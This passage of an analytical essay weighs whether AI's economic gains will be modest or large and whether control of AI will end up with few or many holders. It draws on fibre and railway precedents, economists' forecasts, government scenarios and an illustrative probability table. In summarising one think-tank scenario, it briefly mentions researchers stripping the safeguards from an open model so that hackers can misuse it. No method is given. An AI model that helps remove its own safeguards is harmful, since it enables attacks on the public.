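Telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than anyone needed. By most estimates, less than a tenth of the long-distance fibre in the United States was in use when the boom ended. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, listed assets of $22 billion when it went bankrupt in 2002. A Singaporean company bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. The Indian company VSNL paid $130 million for an undersea network that had cost the American firm Tyco more than $2 billion.

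The original investors had in effect subsidised the new owners, who had paid so little that they could charge low prices and still make a profit. The wholesale price of internet capacity fell by roughly 90% between 2000 and 2005, which helped start-ups such as YouTube send video to millions of people without building networks of their own.

Ownership of local telephone lines, by contrast, became more concentrated. The break-up of AT&T in 1984 had created seven regional companies, and by the end of 2006 mergers had reduced them to three. Anyone could lease long-distance capacity from several sellers, but companies could reach most homes through only one or two lines.

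### Which precedent AI would follow

Four conditions seem to have decided whether a crash led to consolidation or wider access:

| Condition | Railways | Long-distance fibre | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can many independent users share the capacity? | With difficulty, because one company has to coordinate the trains | Yes | Yes, by renting chips |
| How long does unused capacity stay useful? | Decades | Decades | A few years for chips, decades for buildings and power connections |
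| Who has money after the crash? | A few banks | Foreign companies and other newcomers | Large cloud companies and some governments |
| Does everyone depend on something scarce? | Routes into cities | Local lines into homes | Electricity, leading researchers and access to customers |

The first condition favours newcomers. If the whole $480 million cost of training Grok-4 had gone on renting chips, an 80% fall in rents would cut it to $96 million, which many more companies and some universities could afford.

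They would have to act quickly, however. If new chips do twice as much work per dollar every two years, a $100 chip that stands idle for four years is worth at most $25 afterwards, because a new $25 chip can do the same work. It may be worth nothing if it also uses much more electricity than the new one. Unused fibre, by contrast, was still useful years later when YouTube created demand for it. But a collapse might slow the development of new chips, which would help the old ones keep their value for longer.

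If an AI developer failed, much of the equipment it uses would stay with the same owners, because the developer only leases it. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) compares the $482 million that Anthropic spent on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 with the $321.4 billion of leases it had signed but not yet started. Anthropic's chip leases last about five years, while some of its power contracts last 20. Landlords would have empty datacentres and a strong reason to let them at low rents. They would still have the buildings and power connections after the chips became obsolete.

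A failed developer could sell its models, its customer contracts and the chance to hire its staff. Large cloud companies are the obvious buyers, because they have other income and already reach millions of businesses. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2025), the Bank of England cites an industry estimate that AI infrastructure would cost more than $5 trillion over five years, and expects these companies to pay for much of it with money from their own operations. Cloud companies that had borrowed too much might be unable to buy, so a severe crash could leave even fewer bidders than a mild one. Competition authorities could block a purchase, but they find this harder when the developer would otherwise close.

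Open-weight models work against this consolidation, since people can keep using them after their makers fail. A start-up could run one on cheap surplus chips, much as YouTube used cheap fibre. The models would also go out of date more slowly, because closed developers would have less money to train better ones. But the makers of open-weight models would be short of money too, and might stop releasing new ones.

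A collapse would therefore probably widen the use of AI while reducing the number of companies that develop the most capable models. Something similar happened in telecoms, where internet start-ups multiplied while the local phone companies merged. If the gain from AI stayed modest, the surviving developers would be useful businesses with few rivals. The danger is greater if AI later becomes able to do most work without people, because whoever bought the leading developers cheaply would then control far more than the price reflected.

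### Rescue by the state

A government might step in to protect jobs, banks or military suppliers. After Penn Central and other north-eastern railways went bankrupt, the US government combined them into a new company, Conrail, in 1976. It spent about $7 billion on Conrail and sold it to the public in 1987 for less than $2 billion. State ownership kept the trains running, but consolidation continued after the sale, and two larger railways divided Conrail in 1999.

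Governments are now less able to pay for a rescue. The Bank of England warns that rising public debt around the world, relative to national output, makes it harder for governments to respond to shocks. They may find it cheaper to guarantee a failing developer's loans or arrange its sale to a cloud company than to fund it directly. A sale would cost taxpayers little but leave one fewer competitor.

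AI also differs from railways in what the state would gain. A government that owned a leading developer could decide who may use its best model and could deploy that model in its security services. In early 2026 the US government excluded Anthropic from government contracts and labelled it a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court. A company that needed public money to survive would find such a challenge much harder. A rescue could reduce this danger by giving the state non-voting shares and a deadline for selling them, though the government could still threaten to withhold further help.

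### Would companies exploit their users?

Companies under pressure might also try to earn more from the people who already use their products. In its 2026 risk report, the consultancy Eurasia Group predicted that several leading AI companies would adopt business models that threaten social and political stability, as social media companies had. It blamed pressure to produce revenue and a lack of guardrails.

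The prediction was right about advertising at OpenAI. Altman had called ads a "last resort", but ChatGPT began showing them in February 2026. By August they were bringing in $1 billion a year, and the latest figure is $3 billion, about 6% of OpenAI's revenue. Ad revenue is now a fifteenth of the cash OpenAI expects to use up this year, so it would have to grow many times over to close the gap. It has room to grow, because with a billion users ChatGPT would be earning about $3 a year per user from ads, while Meta earns roughly $50.

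Financial distress is a poor explanation for the decision, though. OpenAI announced $122 billion of new funding the month after the ads began, so it introduced them when investors were eager to fund it. Anthropic was also spending heavily, but it mocked the ads in Super Bowl commercials. It sells mainly to businesses, which would not welcome ads in their software.

Pressure has made OpenAI more accommodating to business customers. It has cut its prices, and Huxiu reports that it reversed a decision to stop supplying models to Cursor, a popular coding tool. These customers have influence because they can move to a rival. People who use a free chatbot have less influence, especially if switching would mean starting again without years of past conversations. A company short of money is therefore most likely to exploit its free users.

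There is less evidence that AI companies exploit users through their data. In 2025 Anthropic began to train its models on consumers' chats unless they opted out, but it had just raised $13 billion, and the aim was to improve the models. When OpenAI announced its ads, it promised not to sell conversations to advertisers. Ads in a chatbot also do not show that AI companies are destabilising politics, which was Eurasia Group's larger claim. Ads could become more dangerous if companies let advertisers influence the chatbot's answers, because users might not notice.

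A change of owner could put such promises at risk. When the DNA-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, genetic data from about 15 million customers was among its most valuable assets. A non-profit led by the company's co-founder bought the business for $305 million and agreed to keep its privacy policy, but another buyer might have wanted to change it. People tell chatbots about their health, politics and employers, so a government or a large advertiser might want to buy a failed AI company for its data, even if its models were out of date.

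## How likely each future is

Most economists expect AI to become far more capable by 2030 without changing US growth much. Their forecasts favour the two futures with a small gain, but do not cover who will control AI. Estimating how likely each of the four futures is also requires judging whether a large gain would leave more or fewer people in control.

### What forecasters expect

The survey by Mittal and colleagues, in which every group expected US growth of about 2.5%, also covered jobs, wealth and AI's abilities. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The questions took about eight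 hours to answer.

Participants first judged which of three scenarios would best describe AI in 2030:

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day; unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take five days; drive taxis anywhere people can | 47.4% |
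| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks better than people; years of research in months or days | 14.0% |

An ability counted only if AI could do it as cheaply and reliably as a person, whether or not companies were using it. The other groups gave similar answers. Superforecasters were the most doubtful, giving slow progress a 45% chance and rapid progress 12.6%.

Participants then forecast average annual growth over the five years to 2030 and to 2050, both overall and on the assumption of rapid progress. These are the median forecasts:

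| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2030, if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 2050, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| 2050, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |

Even if AI could outperform people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist would expect growth to reach only the top of the ordinary range, and not until mid-century. But the economists were very unsure, with a typical 80% interval for that case of 1.0% to 7.0%. No group's median was close to the 30% a year that some insiders forecast.

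Economists also expect most people to keep working. In January 2025, 62.6% of US adults had a job or were looking for one. If AI progress is rapid, the median forecast for 2050 is 55%, with an 80% interval from 45.5% to 61%. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall, about ten million jobs, to AI. The median forecast would therefore meet the work test even with very capable AI.

The forecasts for wealth are less reassuring. The richest tenth of US households owned 71.2% of the country's wealth in 2023. Economists expect that share to reach 75% in 2050, or 80% if progress is rapid. It was last that high in 1939, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. Economists also expect workers' share of output to fall from about 55% to 50%, or to 45% with rapid progress. But the richest tenth is more than 30 million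 people, so these forecasts measure inequality, not how many people control AI.

Economists who expected capable AI but ordinary growth mostly argued that companies would take a long time to reorganise around it, as they did with electricity and computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of chips and energy. The 20% of respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles.

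Only 3% of the 4,866 economists and AI experts invited to take the survey completed it. More seriously, the survey prominently displayed past growth figures, which may have pulled the forecasts towards historical rates. Those rates are a good guide in most decades, but they all come from periods when machines could not do most human work.

### Why the experts disagree

Two economists can expect different growth because they disagree about how capable AI will become, or because they disagree about what capable AI will do to the economy. To compare the two, Karger and colleagues combined the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030 into one distribution and split its variance, a measure of how spread out it is, into four parts:

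| Source of the variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from individual economists' stated uncertainty. Of the part that comes from disagreement between economists, 98% (16.1 ÷ (16.1 + 0.3)) concerns AI's effects. This contradicts economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that the dispute was mainly about AI's abilities, not economics.

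The two views are easier to reconcile than they look. Disagreement about capability has little influence in the survey because most economists think even very capable AI would add only about one percentage point to growth. Suppose economist A gives rapid progress a 10% chance and economist B gives it 30%, and both expect growth of 2.4% without it and 3.4% with it. A then expects average growth of 2.5% and B expects 2.7%, a difference of only 0.2 percentage points. If both thought rapid progress would bring growth of 30%, A would expect 5.2% and B 10.7%. Cunningham could therefore well be right about people who expect explosive effects.

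The calculation also wrongly counts some disagreement about which scenario will happen as disagreement about effects, because Karger and colleagues merged the slow and moderate scenarios. Correcting this would not change the result much. The middle half of economists gave the slow scenario a probability between 17% and 60%, but they expected growth to be only about 0.6 percentage points higher in the moderate scenario. By a rough calculation, disagreement about which of the two will happen accounts for less than 2% of the total variance.

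People may also have interpreted "rapid" differently. If one imagined AI that just met the description and another imagined AI that went far beyond it, the calculation would count this as a disagreement about economics. The researchers think this had a limited effect, because participants' written explanations mostly assumed a similar pattern, with software ahead of robots.

### Progress since the survey closed

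AI has improved much since February 2026. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time did so on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

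Some of the slow scenario for 2030 had arguably come true before the survey ended. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, cites METR's estimate that in February the best models could complete about half of software tasks that take a person 12 hours. Two years earlier, the best models had that success rate on four-minute tasks. Neither this estimate nor the Remote Labor Index covers robots, which the scenarios also include.

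Suppose progress this fast was twice as likely on the way to the moderate scenario as on the way to the slow one, and three times as likely on the way to the rapid one. The economists' probabilities for the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios would then change from 39%, 47% and 14% to 22%, 54% and 24%. But their average forecast for growth to 2030 would rise only from 2.5% to 2.6%, because they expected growth of about 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3% in the three scenarios. Even certainty of rapid progress would raise it only to 3.3%. Better models are therefore a weak reason to abandon the economists' forecast unless one also doubts their estimates of growth in each scenario.

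The usual reply to impressive test results is that firms may not use AI even when it is capable. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, found that most US firms used AI lightly or not at all and that its effect on national productivity was still small. They did most of this work by June, before the latest models came out, but companies still have to reorganise to make full use of better models. Freelance projects also come with a clear brief, whereas employees spend much of their time working out what needs doing.

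This reply is weakest for AI research, because developers can use their newest models at once, without waiting for customers or regulators to adapt. GO-Science reports that developers already use AI to speed up key parts of their research, and that this has produced at least one moderate breakthrough. Fully automating this research would probably require AI to have original ideas and to judge work that nobody can check quickly. If AI could do both, the most important change in its abilities might happen while most companies were still using it lightly.

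Some people who disagree about growth have bet on it. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US output per person is at least 15% above its peak as of a year earlier. Because the comparison is with a previous peak, an ordinary recovery from a recession doesn't count.

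At these odds, MacAskill's side gains on average if the chance is above 20%, and Moll's side gains if it is below, so the bet doesn't mean that both sides put the chance at 20%. Moll could win even if AI brought a large gain, because growth of 8% a year would be more than twice the upper limit of the ordinary range but still far below 15%.

### Scenarios that combine growth and control

GO-Science does not estimate how likely its scenarios are, but it says which combinations of capability and control are plausible. Its first set, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), dates from 2023 and includes "AI Disappoints", in which AI improves slowly and investors look for the next big thing. That scenario scores 1 out of 5 for access to AI, the same as one in which technology firms control much more capable systems, so a few organisations could control AI even if it remains weak.

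The 2026 update replaced "AI Disappoints" with "Slow Burn" and gave the new scenario a higher score for access, on the grounds that developers would focus on selling useful products and businesses could easily adapt open-weight models. In the update, a score of 5 for distribution means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier and anyone can afford the best systems.

| Scenario for 2030 | Capability | Distribution | Adoption | Effect on UK growth |
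|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 1 | Minimal |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 3 | Considerable |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 4 | A boom |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 5 | Negative |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 4 | Very large |

AI is equally capable in the Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios. Growth is higher in Open Frontier because cheap open-weight models persuade more businesses to adopt AI, so how widely AI is held can affect how much an economy gains. In Transformation Economy, two US companies have nearly the whole market and open-weight models are about 18 months behind. British growth suffers because profits go abroad and people who lose their jobs spend less. Very capable AI can therefore bring little or no gain to a country that does not own it.

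None of the 2026 scenarios combines very capable AI with many holders. The earlier set had one, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", which scored 5 for both capability and access. GO-Science merged it into Take-Off, in which a partnership between the US government and leading companies controls the best systems, and the public gets them about six months later.

GO-Science wanted a small set of contrasting scenarios, not the likeliest ones, so the omission is not evidence that this future is improbable. But GO-Science does give a reason to expect fewer organisations to have capable AI. Fast progress would probably require amounts of computing power and data that few companies can obtain, while slow progress would give open-weight developers time to catch up.

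*The future of AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), sorts its scenarios by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI. In "Plateau", progress is gradual and several developers compete. Developers run short of good training data, investment dries up, and small open models spread. In one ending, AI becomes a cheap, ordinary tool. The other ending describes how widely shared control could become more concentrated. A group of researchers breaks the safeguards on a powerful open model, and hackers use unrestricted versions of it for a wave of attacks. Governments respond by banning the publication of large models, and small businesses have to buy protection from closed developers.

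"Big AI" combines gradual progress with five dominant American companies. In one ending, a European developer offers a good alternative. In the other, US growth rises by about one percentage point, and the companies fight European regulations by threatening to leave. If growth started at 2.5%, it would reach 3.5%, which is still within the ordinary range. The companies have power over European governments because Europe depends on their products, and that dependence does not require an enormous gain in output.

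In CFG's Plateau scenario, progress levels off by late 2026, but this has not happened. A plateau could still come later, but the data shortage that CFG described has not stopped progress so far.

Countries can also benefit from AI that they do not control. *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026) describes a Financial Times survey of 94 economists, 54% of whom expected many or nearly all G20 members to gain significantly from AI within ten years. Businesses in most of these countries would gain by using other people's models, so income from AI would be spread more widely than control over it.

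### An illustrative estimate

The four futures need definite boundaries before anyone can give them probabilities. Suppose that a modest gain means average US growth of at most 3.5% a year over the ten years to 2036. Suppose also that AI has many holders if, at the end of that period, at least five independent organisations, not all under one government, control models close to the best in existence. Three probabilities then determine the rest. The numbers here are illustrative, not the result of a survey:

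- **A modest gain: 60 to 85%, with 70% as a middle value.** In the economists' combined distribution, about a quarter of the probability lies above 3.4% growth for the five years to 2030, which suggests a figure near 75%. Growth varies less over ten years than over five, which is a reason to go higher. Progress since the survey, and the chance that it steered people towards historical rates, are reasons to go lower.
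- **Many holders if the gain is modest: 50 to 80%, with 70% in the middle.** Slow progress helps rivals and open-weight developers keep up, but a collapse in investment could leave only a few companies at the frontier.
- **Many holders if the gain is large: 20 to 40%, with 30% in the middle.** A large gain may depend on automated AI research, which could turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one, and governments would have a stronger motive to take control. Rivals have stayed close so far, so the chance is well above zero.

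In the middle case, the probability of a small gain with many holders is 0.70 × 0.70 = 49%. The other futures follow in the same way:

| Assumptions, in the order above | Small gain, few holders | Small gain, many holders | Large gain, few holders | Large gain, many holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle (70%, 70%, 30%) | 21% | 49% | 21% | 9% |
| Slow and open (85%, 80%, 40%) | 17% | 68% | 9% | 6% |
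| Fast and closed (60%, 50%, 20%) | 30% | 30% | 32% | 8% |
| Lowest and highest values within the ranges | 12–43% | 30–68% | 9–32% | 3–16% |

In the middle case, a modest gain with many holders is the most likely future, at slightly under 50%. A large gain with few holders, the future that worries Hadshar, has about a 20% chance. That chance depends mostly on how likely a large gain is. Raising the probability of a modest gain from 60% to 85%, with nothing else changed, lowers it from 28% to about 11%. Raising the probability of many holders after a large gain from 20% to 40% lowers it only from 24% to 18%.

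Estimating the two questions separately and multiplying the answers would be a mistake, because very capable AI may itself concentrate control. In the middle case, the chance of a large gain is 30% and the chance of few holders is 21% + 21% = 42%. Multiplying them gives 13% for a large gain with few holders, the most dangerous future, when the true figure is 21%.

Because of this link, learning that control had ended up with a few people would raise the chance of a large gain in the middle case from 30% to 50% (21 ÷ 42). But if there were few developers because a crash had bankrupted the others, a small gain would become more likely.

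### What to watch for

The survey's forecasts for 2030 provide some thresholds for judging the size of the gain. Economists expect output per hour to grow by 2.5% a year in the moderate scenario and 3.2% in the rapid one. They expect people to use generative AI in 8% of working hours if progress is slow, 13% if it is moderate and 24% if it is rapid. The table's thresholds for the Remote Labor Index and AI research are rougher judgements.

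| Observation | Date | Favours a small gain | Favours a large gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on the Remote Labor Index | End of 2027 | Below 60% | Above 90% |
| Share of a leading developer's research that AI does from idea to result | End of 2028 | Under 10% | More than half |
| Share of US adults who have a job or want one | Start of 2030 | 61% or more | 59% or less |
| Share of US working hours in which people use generative AI | 2030 | 13% or less | 24% or more |
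| Average annual growth in US output per hour, 2027 to 2030 | Early 2031 | 2.5% or less | 3.5% or more |

Growth in output per hour deserves the most weight because it measures the gain itself, but that evidence will also arrive last. The share of people in work can fall simply because the population is ageing, and the Remote Labor Index measures only capability. A score above 90% on the index in 2027, followed by productivity growth of 2% until 2030, would strongly support the economists who say that capable AI has modest effects.

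Automated research would be the earliest sign of very fast growth. Outsiders cannot measure it, so developers would have to publish the figures or let independent auditors check them.

The number of holders requires separate measurements:

| Observation | Date | Favours many holders | Favours few holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag of the best open-weight model on private benchmarks | End of 2028 | Nine months or less | 18 months or more |
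| Time between finishing a leading model and selling it to the public | End of 2028 | Four months or less | Six months or more, with early access for one government |
| Independent developers within six months of the best model | End of 2030 | Five or more, in at least two countries | One or two |

The 18-month lag and the pair of dominant companies come from Transformation Economy, and the six-month wait for public access comes from Take-Off. The wait for public access is the most useful of these observations if AI research speeds up, because a developer could then pull ahead in private.

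A collapse in AI spending would affect both questions. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists consider it the most likely cause of the next US recession, which they most often expect in 2029 or later. The largest cloud companies plan to invest $500 billion more than they did in 2026. If they instead cut their investment by a quarter in a single year before 2030, a small gain would become more likely, at least for that decade. The number of holders would then depend on whether newcomers or a few cloud companies bought the failed developers.
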